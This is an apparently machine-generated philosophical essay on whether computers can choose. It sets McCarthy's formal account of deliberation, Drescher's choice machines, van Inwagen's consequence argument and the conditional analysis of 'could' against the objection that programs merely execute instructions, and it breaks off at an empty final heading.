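# Can a Machine Choose? The Computer Analogy Objection to Machine Agency and the Reply from Human Choice

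## What the objection says

The computer analogy objection to machine agency is that a computer only carries out its program and so never chooses anything, and that comparing human beings to computers therefore leaves out human choice. The dispute is a branch of the older one about free will. It also matters in practice, because many people treat the capacity to choose as a condition of responsibility, and anyone who thinks a machine cannot choose will look for a human being to answer for what it does. The objection seems to have no single standard statement, and several authors hold different parts of it.

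To make a move, a chess program lists the legal moves, computes the replies each would allow, scores the positions that could follow, and plays the move with the best score. Did it choose that move?

David McAllester, a professor of artificial intelligence, discussed the question on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He wrote that a deterministic process produces the program's move, but the program still has options in the sense that the rules allow it several moves. A person who has not yet decided between two courses of action seemed to him no different from a computer that has not finished its calculation. One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it can go in different directions depending on its launch angle and speed.

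Part of this disagreement is about words. A program is a set of instructions that a computer follows, the input is the data it receives (here the position on the board), and the output is what it produces (the move). A mechanism is any system whose behaviour follows from the states and interactions of its parts under the laws of nature, whether or not those laws leave room for chance. Deliberation means comparing possible actions, usually by their expected consequences, to decide what to do, and the actions compared are called options. The rock and the chess computer are both mechanisms, but nothing in the rock compares two directions of flight, so it has no options, while the chess program often has dozens. These definitions do not resolve the reader's deeper complaint, because he preferred a definition of free will that excludes all determined behaviour.

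"Choice" is harder to define without taking sides. In *What is "choosing"?* (2011), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne found two ideas in dictionary entries for "choose". Some entries define choosing as selecting between alternatives. Others seemed to him to imply that the chooser could have made another decision at that very moment. The chess program plainly selects between alternatives, and both sides can accept this. Critics of machine agency mean something stronger by "choice", and much of the argument is over what that is.

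Authors also define "agent" differently. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. On his account, an agent has free will only if it also has alternatives to choose from. The critics instead make the ability to choose a condition of agency itself.

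Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. (*Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a looser version that covers only what happens afterwards.) Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. An incompatibilist need not believe that the world is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) describes the position as the claim that if determinism turned out to be true, nobody would ever have had free will. Engineers use "deterministic" more narrowly, for a program that always gives the same output from the same starting state and input. A program can be deterministic in this sense even if the world is not, and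 critics of machine agency usually seem to have this sense in mind.

### Two claims under one phrase

People who reject "the computer analogy" may be claiming that people are not like computers, because people choose, or that computers are not agents, because they only execute instructions. Richard Wilson, a reader from Bicester, made both claims in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* replying to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He wrote that evolution has given people brains that enable them to make choices, and that the idea that brains are computers is wrong. He added that the computer he was writing on "has no choice" and is an automaton, whereas he is a self-determining being.

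A sceptic can agree with Wilson about the computer and conclude that people are in the same position. Coyne leans that way. In another post, *Brother Blackford weighs in on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), he complained that if free will were only the ability to do one thing when faced with many, computers would already have it, and he asked how a program that responds to its surroundings differs from a human brain.

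The claim about people, by contrast, depends on the claim about machines, because human choice distinguishes people from computers only if computers do not choose. Critics support the claim about machines with two quite different arguments.

### The argument from determination

The more familiar of them has four steps:

1. A computer's program, its input and the laws governing its hardware fix its output.
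2. An output fixed in this way is not a choice.
3. An agent must be able to choose.
4. So no computer is an agent.

Wilson's letter contains a short version of step 1, that a robot's next state follows automatically from its current state and inputs. If *s* is the machine's internal state, including the stored program, and *i* is its input, then *s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *i*(*t*)), where the hardware determines the function *f*. The state at any later time therefore depends only on the starting state and the sequence of inputs, whether or not the programmer could have foreseen it.

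The critic can answer the apparent counterexample that another reader of McAllester's answer proposed, a program that picks at random between equally good moves. If the randomness comes from a physical source of chance, the starting state and the inputs no longer determine the move, but the critic can add the result of the draw to the list in step 1 and make the same argument. A move settled by chance seems no more of a choice than one settled by calculation, and possibly less of one.

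The objection depends mostly on step 2, which applies incompatibilism to choice and is not specific to computers. The philosopher Susan Wolf's "perfect android", an example from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, helps explain the step's appeal. The android passes for a human being in every way, but its programmer has programmed its actions, choices and thinking, and stays connected to it to program its responses from moment to moment. Many people will be reluctant to say that the android chooses anything.

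The source of the reluctance is less clear. The android's behaviour is determined, but somebody also steers it while it acts, which isn't true of a chess program during a game. A critic who relies on the android still has to show that determination alone would rule out choice.

Step 3 is also open to dispute. Someone who adopts List's definition could accept steps 1 and 2 and still call the chess program an agent, though one that never chooses, if its record of the board and its scoring rule count as beliefs and desires.

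A court has relied on something close to step 1. In April 2017 a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether on an exchange run by another firm, Quoine. It made seven trades at 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, and no human knew of them until they were over. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine pleaded mistake, a defence that requires the other side to have known, or at least had reason to know, of the mistake. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) therefore had to decide whose knowledge counts when computers do the trading. The judge wrote that the programs in the case "do and only do what they have been programmed to do", have no mind of their own and do not know why they are doing something. He likened them to a kitchen blender. He did not extend this to every computer, and he expected the law to develop, particularly for machines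 that could be said to have a mind of their own. On appeal, according to the Law Gazette, Singapore's highest court reversed a finding of breach of trust but upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract.

The judge was settling a question about knowledge in contract law and did not need to separate his reasons, but they are distinct. His point that the programs are deterministic is a premise for the argument from determination. His point that they do not know why they are doing something is about an ability they lack, and it would still apply if they acted at random.

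### The argument from a missing capacity

Critics who make this second kind of complaint argue that computers do not choose because they lack some capacity that choosing requires. Their argument does not need step 2. A compatibilist can accept it and still say that people, who have the capacity, do choose, whether or not their choices are determined.

Authors disagree about what machines lack. James Moor, in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, reserves the term "full ethical agent" for beings with consciousness, intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about something) and free will. His main example is a normal adult human, and he leaves open whether robots could ever qualify. List mentions Farnsworth (2017), who thinks the main obstacle for present robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", roughly systems whose parts exist for and by means of the whole, as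 an organism's do. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can decide but denied that they can choose.

Simon (2020), in the student paper *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, goes further than Moor and argues that robots are not and cannot become moral agents, because they lack intentionality and free will. Simon says they lack these because they can act only on what people have programmed them to do. That is close to the argument from determination, and it gives little support if step 2 is false. The claim that robots lack some capacity is a separate objection only when a critic has separate grounds for it.

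Such grounds are probably partly factual, and facts about machines change. Even if a critic is right that a 2005 chess program lacks some capacity, that doesn't show that every possible computer must lack it. The argument from determination would apply to all computers if its steps were true.

### Lovelace and Turing

The best-known early remark in this area is about originality rather than choice. Ada Lovelace made it in the long notes she added to her English translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed. In the last note of *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843), she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She added that it can do whatever people know how to order it to perform, and that it can follow mathematical analysis but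 cannot anticipate any analytical truths. She was warning readers against overrating a remarkable invention and then, in reaction, undervaluing it.

Her notes do bear on that question. She described the punched cards as compelling the mechanism to operate in a certain order, which is close to step 1. She also explained how the Engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions. At one point it performs a subtraction, then finishes the current number if the result is zero, or goes on to further operations if the result is greater than zero. She even wrote that the column of discs holding a later result of this sort "decides" which of two courses the machine will follow. So she already had in mind a machine whose course depends on a result it has computed, and she saw no conflict between this and the statement that it originates nothing.

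The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) discussed her remark in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio. He agreed that it described how people used computers at the time, with a mathematician planning the whole procedure in advance, but not that it set a limit on what computers could do. He said that a machine does only what its orders require, but the people who give the orders need not know what will come of them, just as one can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. This is a fair answer on originality, but it does not weaken step 1, because a result can surprise the programmer and still be fixed.

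Turing then said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed digital computer is completely determined. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will but nobody can tell from their behaviour, in which case even a perfect mechanical imitation of a person would be a sham. He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. He also suggested that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could make a machine *appear* to have free will, but said that a random element would not solve his main problem of how to program a machine to imitate a brain.

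Neither of Turing's ways out seems to challenge step 2. He did not list the compatibilist's alternative, that a completely determined system might still have free will.

Elsewhere in the talk, Turing came close to the reply that defenders of machine agency now usually give, though his conclusion was about behaviour rather than choice. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine by computing what that machine would print out. So if brains are a sort of machine, Turing argued, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He admitted that this assumes the computer has enough storage and speed. It also assumes that calculation could in principle predict what a brain does, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on the basis of quantum mechanics.

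### The reply to be tested

The reply, known as the parity argument, is that people are mechanisms and people choose, so being a mechanism cannot by itself rule out choosing.

Most of the questions that decide between the objection and this reply concern step 2. One is how a machine can deliberate, since a system with no options has nothing to choose between. Others are whether a determined chooser could have done otherwise, and whether anything still depends on a choice that earlier events have fixed. It also matters why a deliberator treats its own choice as open, because a critic may take that sense of openness as evidence that real choices are not determined. The argument from a missing capacity raises the question of what calculation leaves out, and it could succeed even if step 2 is false. The question of whether human choice undermines the objection bears on both arguments. Whether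 present AI systems choose depends on step 1, on whether step 2 is true, and on which capacities those systems have.

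## How a machine can deliberate

A machine that deliberates needs a list of the actions it can take, a model that predicts the result of each, a ranking of those results, and a rule for performing the action whose result ranks highest. Programmers have built such machines since the early days of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, describes the simplest kind in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). This planner receives a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another, and it searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

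The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave an even smaller example in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). An agent lives in a virtual world whose program fixes everything that will happen there. There is some fruit on the agent's right and a cliff on its left. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It gives the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, so it moves right.

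*7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6* (2012) describes a tic-tac-toe program built along these lines. The program lists its possible moves and the opponent's possible next moves, and for each it predicts that it will win, that the opponent will win, or that nobody will. It ranks a winning move first and a square where the opponent would win second, apparently because that is the square to block. If nobody is about to win, it picks a move at random, which the programmer called an arbitrary addition. The programmer traced one failure to block a winning move to a false prediction that nobody was going to win. The ranking and the rule had worked as intended.

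The list of actions does not have to be complete. A reader of Computational Complexity who described himself as an International Master, the chess rank below grandmaster, recalled telling David McAllester that he usually considered two or three moves in a position. McAllester, he said, could not believe the number was so low.

### McCarthy's formulas

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, put this kind of deliberation into logical notation in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005). He divided the mechanism that chooses an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second decides which action is preferable and does it. He wrote that readers who objected on philosophical grounds to calling this free will could call it "imitation free will".

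His notation is the situation calculus, a logical language for describing what events lead to. The basic paper on it is McCarthy and Hayes (1969), *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which aimed at a program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its goal. The 2005 paper needs four terms:

- `Result(e, s)` is the situation that follows if event *e* occurs in situation *s*.
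- `Prefers(actor, s1, s2)` means that the actor prefers situation *s1* to situation *s2*.
- `Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)` is the action that the actor selects in *s* when the options are *a1* and *a2*.
- `Occurs(e, s)` means that *e* actually happens in *s*, so that the next situation is `Result(e, s)`.

With the notation slightly tidied, the theory consists of two statements:

`Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2`

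`Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)`

The formula for Choose compares the two results and returns *a1* if the actor prefers the result of *a1*, and *a2* otherwise. An actor with no preference does *a2*, so the order of the list breaks ties. The formula for Occurs makes the selected action happen.

McCarthy's example is a man he calls greedy John. In situation S0, John can do A1, which leads to situation S1, or A2, which leads to S2. He would have $2 million in S1 and $1 million in S2, and he always prefers a situation in which he is richer. John therefore prefers S1, which is `Result(A1, S0)`, to S2, which is `Result(A2, S0)`. The formula for Choose then returns A1, and the formula for Occurs implies that John does A1. Someone who knew these facts about John could deduce his action with certainty.

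McCarthy's example leaves out the statements needed to establish that A1 and A2 are the only actions available, and it assumes John's greed without offering a theory of preference. The formulas also use the same Result function for what John expects and what actually happens, so John cannot be mistaken. McCarthy relaxed this in his comments, where he wrote that the results an agent computes are approximate situations it uses to make decisions, not complete states of the world. A real agent can therefore get them wrong, as the tic-tac-toe program did. He thought that adding more options, or probabilities for the results, would make the formulas longer without changing the nature of the theory.

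### A branching theory inside a deterministic process

Taken alone, the statements about Result describe a future that branches at S0, because they cover both of John's actions without specifying which one he will do. The branching ends only when we add the statements about what John prefers and how he selects. McCarthy's main point is that a deterministic process can use a branching theory as a tool. The branches are part of the actor's predictions about a world that goes only one way.

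A system that has to find the best action cannot go straight to the action it will in fact take. Yudkowsky explains that the algorithm has to assume each of several actions in turn, work out what would follow, and compare the results. All but one of these assumptions will turn out to be false. In Drescher's example, the agent has to predict what moving left would lead to, and that prediction keeps it away from the cliff, so it never moves left.

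Determinism does not hinder such predictions, and it may help. In the Reason interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*, Daniel Dennett imagined someone who has to cross a field during a lightning storm. If the lightning is deterministic, the person has some hope of learning when it will strike and timing the run, but if it is completely random, they have none.

It is harder to explain where the predictions come from. McCarthy wrote John's predictions into the example. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a technical paper on what it means to make good decisions, points out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, and asks what "would happen" if it selected another. In chess, the rules answer this by specifying the position after every legal move, including the moves that nobody makes. Outside games,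 no such rules exist, so an account of deliberation has to explain what a prediction about an untaken action describes.

### A game with four endings

Consider a game in which the program makes one move, the opponent replies once, and the program then receives a score. The program plays for a high score, and the opponent plays to keep it low.

| Program's move | Possible scores after the reply | Score if the opponent replies well |
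|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 or 6 | 5 |

The program works backwards from the scores. After move A the opponent would choose the reply worth 3, so A is worth min(3, 9) = 3. After move B the opponent would choose the reply worth 5, so B is worth min(5, 6) = 5. The program plays B because it has the higher value. Move A could lead to the 9, the best score in the game, but a competent opponent would never allow it.

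The program's choice depends on its model of the opponent as well as on the scores. If it expected the opponent to pick a reply by tossing a coin, A would be worth (3 + 9)/2 = 6 on average and B (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, so it would play A.

Now suppose another program contains only the instruction to play B in the starting position. Against a competent opponent, it plays exactly as the first program does, although it contains no scores, no replies and no mention of A. It is a lookup table with one row. McCarthy gave larger examples. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a program to look up its move in each one, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson had built chess programs that look up their moves in endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy denied that such a program has free will even in his simple sense, however well it plays.

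### Choice machines and situation-action machines

In Drescher's terms, the program that works out the scores is a choice machine, and the lookup table is a situation-action machine. Dennett, who credits Drescher with the phrase "choice machine", compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in a wallet and, when an important decision comes up, follows the matching rule without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen if it took each action, and selects according to how much it values the outcomes. Drescher discusses the same contrast in *Good and Real* (2006), where he calls the second kind "prediction-value" machinery. McCarthy thought Drescher's notion corresponded pretty well to his own.

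Drescher and McCarthy both define choosing by the steps a system goes through. In a passage quoted in Tom Clark's review of the book (2006), Drescher says that choosing means working out the result of each possible action and then picking one because of one's preference for its result. The lookup table does not work out these results. McCarthy concluded that whether a system has free will in his sense depends on "its structure and not just on its behavior".

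We can treat the two programs differently because they make the same moves only while the game stays the same. When the scores change, the choice machine switches moves only if another move has become better. Suppose the score of 3 becomes 7. Move A is now worth min(7, 9) = 7 and B is still worth 5, so the choice machine switches to A, while the table goes on playing B until somebody rewrites it. If instead the 9 becomes 100, the choice machine still plays B, as it should, because the opponent would still answer A with the reply worth 3.

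A programmer could build a machine that passes this test by looking up its moves in a table. If each of the four scores is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 versions of the game, and a table with 10,000 rows could hold the right move for every one. An observer who only changed the scores within that range could not distinguish this machine from one that works out its moves. A system's response to changed payoffs is therefore evidence about its structure, and often very good evidence, but choosing cannot consist of responding correctly to those changes.

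Lookup tables also quickly become impractical. McCarthy thought direct lookup was infeasible for the full game of chess, and he conjectured that successful chess programs must compare consequences. A neural network trained to go straight from a position to a strong move would be hard to judge against this conjecture, because nobody writes a table or a search into it. One would have to look inside the network to find out what it does. One would also have to look inside a language model to find out whether it plans.

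Some real programs combine stored moves with calculation. The International Master on Computational Complexity noted that chess programs take their opening moves from a "book" of stored lines and calculate only after leaving it. By the structural criterion, such a program starts choosing partway through the game, when it begins to calculate.

The lookup table also helps show what is right and what is wrong in the complaint that a computer only carries out its program. Somebody had to work out that B was the better move before writing it into the table. If anyone chose B, that person did, and the machine merely carries out the decision. The programmer of the choice machine need not have considered this game and may have no idea which move is better. A critic can still argue that the machine's goal is not its own, since the programmer instructed it to seek a high score, but the machine does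 compare A with B.

A machine's choosing may still be rudimentary. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) treated free will as a matter of degree: an automobile has none, a chess program has a little, and a human has a lot. A typical chess program compares only the scores of its moves, while people compare the consequences themselves in some detail. People can also think about their options as a whole. For example, a chess player may try to "cramp" an opponent by leaving them few moves that are not disastrous.

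### Apes, frogs and habits

If choosing depends on internal structure, it should be possible to investigate which animals do it. McCarthy doubted that many do. He proposed a thought experiment with apes and hoped that somebody who worked with them would try it or something similar.

In the basic version, an ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side or the other of a shelf. A baffle then deflects the prize to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter resets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. An ape that predicts where the prize will go can always win it. But so can an ape that has learned a rule for which way to move the lever for each position of the baffle, and such an ape would be a situation-action machine.

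McCarthy therefore suggested a sequence of six baffles. Each has two settings, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape would train on 32 of them, and the experimenter would then see whether it could manage the other 32 without further trial and error. An ape that had only memorised the training cases would have a 1 in 2³² chance, or about one in four billion, of guessing all of the other 32 correctly. McCarthy thought success would make it reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the successive bounces.

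That conclusion depends on how the experimenter arranges the baffles. If the prize always struck the last baffle, and that baffle alone determined which animal received it, an ape could ignore the first five and learn a simple rule about the sixth. The experiment would need a layout in which no such simple rule gives the right answer.

For frogs, McCarthy proposed looking for evidence in the brain. He believed that a frog facing two flies simply reacts to what it sees. He said he would give up this belief if physiologists found that the part of the frog's brain that responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth also becomes active when the frog merely sees a fly. The frog would also have to run through the tastes of the two flies in turn and then pick between them consistently. This would be fairly direct evidence that the frog lists its options, predicts their results and ranks them.

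Humans would not always pass such tests. McCarthy observed that a person who blinks protects the eye without comparing outcomes, whereas someone who weighs the risk of an eye injury before walking through some bushes is choosing. He added that much human action is a direct reaction to the present situation, and that one effect of practice is to replace deliberate choice with an immediate response.

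This is a problem for the criterion. A woman who locks her front door every night without thinking has not compared locking it with leaving it open, yet most people would say she locks it by choice, and would blame her if she made a habit of leaving it unlocked. A defender can answer that she can start comparing again when something changes, such as when her son is out late without a key. That seems right, but it means an action can count as chosen because of a comparison the person was ready to make but didn't. Neither McCarthy's formulas nor Drescher's definition covers this case.

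### The thrown rock

McAllester mentioned the chess program's legal moves while arguing on Computational Complexity that free will is compatible with determinism, because being free simply means having options. The reader who brought up the thrown rock had a fair point against this wording. The rules of chess allow a lookup table the same moves as a choice machine. And if having options only requires that some set of rules permit several outcomes, then a rock has options too, since the laws of motion permit it to fly in many directions.

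The structural criterion deals with the objection by locating the options in the machine's own comparison instead of in the rules. An engineer can find the score a chess program has stored for a move, change it, and watch the program play a different move. The rock, by contrast, contains nothing that represents a path it does not take. Its launch angle and speed lead directly to a single path, so it is at most a very simple situation-action machine.

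Yudkowsky makes a related point about a world that contains only apples and tables. It is easy to say what it means for three apples to be on a table there, but very hard to say what in that world would make it true that there *could* have been four. He concludes that this kind of possibility belongs to an agent's model of the world. On this view, the other directions the rock could have flown are in the mind of the person who describes it.

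The rock does not compare paths, though a critic might reply that physics sometimes describes it as if it did. Physicists can calculate the path of a thrown object by considering the possible paths between its starting point and its end point and picking the one for which a certain quantity is smallest. The physicist does the comparing in this calculation, and the rock contains no record of the other paths and no stored value that anyone could alter to make it fly differently.

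Another reader of McAllester's piece asked whether a submarine can swim, presumably to suggest that the question was only about a word. It is partly about a word, but the rock, the lookup table and the choice machine also differ in ways that an engineer could discover without any opinion about how to use "choice".

### "The outcome was already determined"

A critic may still object that the machine carries out the steps of choosing without really choosing, because the outcome was determined beforehand. Drescher calls this a non sequitur. By the same reasoning, he says, nobody really adds up a list of numbers, because the total was determined beforehand. The adding still takes place, and he regards choice as another kind of computation. In the passage Clark quotes, Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which really does exert force even if earlier conditions determined what it would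 do.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that determinism makes the process unreal or idle. Drescher points out that an agent that correctly anticipates the results of its options will achieve its goals better than one that acts at random, or one that sees no point in doing anything in particular because the future is fixed. That is also why he would expect natural selection to favour such agents in a virtual world large enough for them to evolve. (He goes on to argue that an agent can have a choice even about certain facts concerning the past, which is much more controversial.)

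Addition is a convenient comparison for Drescher, though, because nobody thinks a total has to be open before somebody works it out. Many people do think a choice has to be open before somebody makes it. A critic might prefer to compare choosing with a raffle, which a fixed result does seem to spoil. If the organisers have agreed on the winner in advance, somebody can still turn the drum and read out a ticket, but most people would deny that it was a real draw.

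The organisers' agreement spoils the raffle, probably because it bypasses the drum, so that the same person would have won however the tickets had fallen. If nobody interferes and the laws of motion alone settle which ticket comes out, people accept the draw, and few would object on learning that those laws are deterministic. The chess program is more like the honest raffle. Earlier events fix its move, but they do so through its comparison of moves, and different scores could have led to a different move. A critic can still insist that a choice, unlike a raffle, requires the rejected move to have been possible when the program rejected it, and the comparison with addition does nothing to meet that demand.

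## Whether a determined chooser could do otherwise

If determinism is true, it is hard to see how a rejected option could have been possible. Peter van Inwagen developed this difficulty into the consequence argument, probably the most discussed modern argument for incompatibilism. Gustafsson (2017) gives a simple version in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*: if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either.

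### The consequence argument

*The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) describes a judge who need only raise his right hand at time T to stop an execution. He deliberates calmly, without pressure, drugs or paralysis, then keeps his hand down, and the criminal is put to death. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

He describes abilities in an unusual way, as abilities to "render" propositions false. A man who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the proposition that he did not reach Chicago by midnight. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before the judge's birth, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics joined into one statement. The argument then runs:

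1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. If so, then a judge who could have raised his hand could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L entail P, then he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
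7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of determinism, and premise 2 holds because a complete description of the world at T includes the position of the judge's hand. Premises 3 and 4 depend on what it means to render something false. Raising the hand would render P false, and whatever renders P false also renders false any statement that entails P.

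Van Inwagen supports premise 5 with the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. If both parts are true, he can make the whole statement false only by going to Alaska, since nobody can now change what happened in 1588. Likewise, the judge cannot change the world as it was before his birth, so he could make "P₀ and L" false only by making the laws false.

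To support premise 6, van Inwagen imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator that would push protons past the speed of light. The experiment costs too much, so nobody ever runs it, and nothing ever travels faster than light. Even so, he says, "nothing travels faster than light" would not be a law, because somebody could have shown it to be false. He thinks the same would follow if someone could falsify a supposed law just by raising a hand.

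He expected some philosophers to answer that people's everyday tests for whether someone could have acted otherwise never involve determinism. He thought they should instead say which premise is wrong.

In his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen restated the argument in terms of what people have a choice about. Sider, in *Van Inwagen’s Consequence Argument*, a handout for students, calls a truth "unalterable" if nothing anyone has ever been able to do might have made it false. The argument needs two rules:

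- Every necessary truth is unalterable.
- If *p* is unalterable, and "if *p* then *q*" is unalterable, then *q* is unalterable.

Given determinism, it is a necessary truth that if the laws and the distant past are as they are, the judge keeps his hand down. The laws and the distant past are unalterable. Applying the second rule twice, we can infer that it is also unalterable that the judge keeps his hand down.

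The word "might" in Sider's definition fixes an earlier fault. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin, though somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody could have ensured that it did. The same is true of tails. But anyone who tossed it would have made it land one way or the other. Somebody therefore had a choice about the conjunction of these two truths, though nobody had a choice about either one, and the original rules did not allow this. The problem does not arise if a truth counts as unalterable only when nothing anyone could do *might* make it false. A toss might have produced heads, so the truth that the coin does not land heads is no longer unalterable. Gustafsson argues that only one of the two premises needs this stronger reading.

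Van Inwagen's argument is about people, but a critic of machine agency can adapt it. A chess program has no choice about what determines its move, so it has no choice about its move. This version assumes only that the computer is reliable, but it still relies on the second rule, so the critic still has to answer anyone who says that the judge could have raised his hand.

### Would have, had she chosen to

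According to the conditional analysis, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. The judge passes this test because nothing was wrong with his arm, while a paralysed judge would fail it. Determinism does not prevent the judge from passing, since the test concerns what would have happened if he had chosen differently.

The analysis also applies to choice machines. The program that plays move B because A is worth 3 and B is worth 5 could have played A, in this sense, because it would have done so if A had been worth more than B.

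Anyone who accepts the conditional analysis must still reject one of van Inwagen's premises. In a deterministic world, if the judge had raised his hand, either the distant past or the laws would have been different, and the analysis does not settle which. Van Inwagen offered no analysis of "can" himself, but he held that his premises are reasons to reject any analysis that conflicts with them. A compatibilist can reply that the ordinary difference between the two judges is at least as certain as premises 5 and 6.

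A more direct problem goes back to a 1968 paper by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz illustrates it with someone so afraid of spiders that she cannot even choose to touch one. She would touch a spider if she chose to, so the conditional analysis implies that she can. But because she can't bring herself to make that choice, it seems that she can't touch it.

One might add that she must also have been able to *choose* to touch the spider. But "able to choose" needs an analysis too. If it means that she would have chosen to touch the spider if she had chosen to choose that, we can ask again whether she could have made that earlier choice. The incompatibilist can then say that determinism puts everybody in her position with respect to every choice they don't make.

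Schwarz himself doubts the example. He thinks a phobia, like other fears, makes a person want very badly to avoid something, so the person still has the option of touching the spider but places a very low value on it. This is plausible for many phobias, but the analysis still fails in other cases. A woman in a coma would probably get up if she chose to, but nobody thinks she can.

Two chess programs suggest how the analysis might be improved. Neither ever castles. The first evaluates castling and gives it a very low score. The second never evaluates it, because a programming error left castling off its list of moves. Both would castle if castling scored highest, but in the second it never can, however good the move. The first program resembles Schwarz's account of the phobia, and the second resembles Lehrer's. A defender of the analysis could therefore say that an agent could have taken an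 option if the agent compared it with others and would have taken it given better reasons for it. The woman in the coma no longer meets this condition, because she isn't comparing any options.

Some people will still find this too weak. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List objects that accounts of this kind consider only what would have happened if the world had been slightly different. He thinks this weakens the notion of free will, because responsible agents see themselves as sometimes facing real forks in the road. The program would have played A if the scores had been different, but the critic wants to know whether it could have played A with the scores as they were.

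### "Could" as a label in a search

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Possibility and Could-ness* partly to answer the objection that a machine can't choose because it couldn't have done anything else. He explains "could" by describing what a planning program has to keep track of.

Such a program builds a set of states that it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose, without driving anywhere while it plans. Its own basic actions must be marked "reachable" from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Similarly, a person who can throw a rock, and knows that the rock would break a window, can break the window.

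A planner also needs a mark for what it has ruled out. Suppose the task is to cover a board with dominoes, and someone colours the squares grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. If the board has unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares, the planner can mark the task "impossible" and stop trying. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear that physics allows only one future, they put the "impossible" mark on every action except one. This clashes with their sense that several actions are reachable, and they conclude that one of the two must be an illusion.

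Yudkowsky answers that both can be correct, because they use different senses of "could". He imagines a man called NonSuicidalGuy standing on a cliff. The man could jump, since he knows which movements would take him over the edge. But it is also physically impossible that he will hit the ground, because his way of deciding would never select the jump. Yudkowsky also points out that "I could have a heart attack at any time" is about probability and does not mean "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to".

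A reader of *Possibility and Could-ness* objected that, by the same reasoning, Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if Mars were different. But "if I wanted" refers to a change in whatever compares a system's options, and Mars, like the thrown rock, has nothing that compares options.

A more serious problem is that a mark can be wrong. Schwarz describes a robot with a command that normally raises its left arm but, when the robot stands next to a wall, only presses the arm against it. If the robot does not know about the wall, its planner will mark "left arm raised" as reachable, even though the robot cannot raise its arm. Marks can also be missing. A person who has never thought of jumping off a cliff in a silly costume could still do it, and another reader pointed out that a search may never list many such possibilities. So what an agent could do must depend on which routes would work, whatever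 marks it has made. Yudkowsky's wording, that I could reach a state by taking a certain action if I wanted to, seems to allow for this. It also makes his account a version of the conditional analysis.

It therefore also faces Lehrer's problem. NonSuicidalGuy cannot choose to jump, yet Yudkowsky accepts that NonSuicidalGuy could jump. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that choosing does not require a physical possibility of having chosen differently. A later reader replied that this was a matter of definition, and that to someone who thinks choices need real possibilities, Yudkowsky probably sounds as if he is saying that unicorns exist but don't have horns.

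I think the disagreement is more than verbal, since Yudkowsky's account identifies the sense of "could" that a planner uses. A critic who infers from "the program's move was fixed" that "the program had only one reachable move" has confused two senses of "could". But van Inwagen did not make that inference. His argument starts from the past and the laws of nature, and explaining why people feel free does not show which of his premises is false.

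### Possibility at the level of agents

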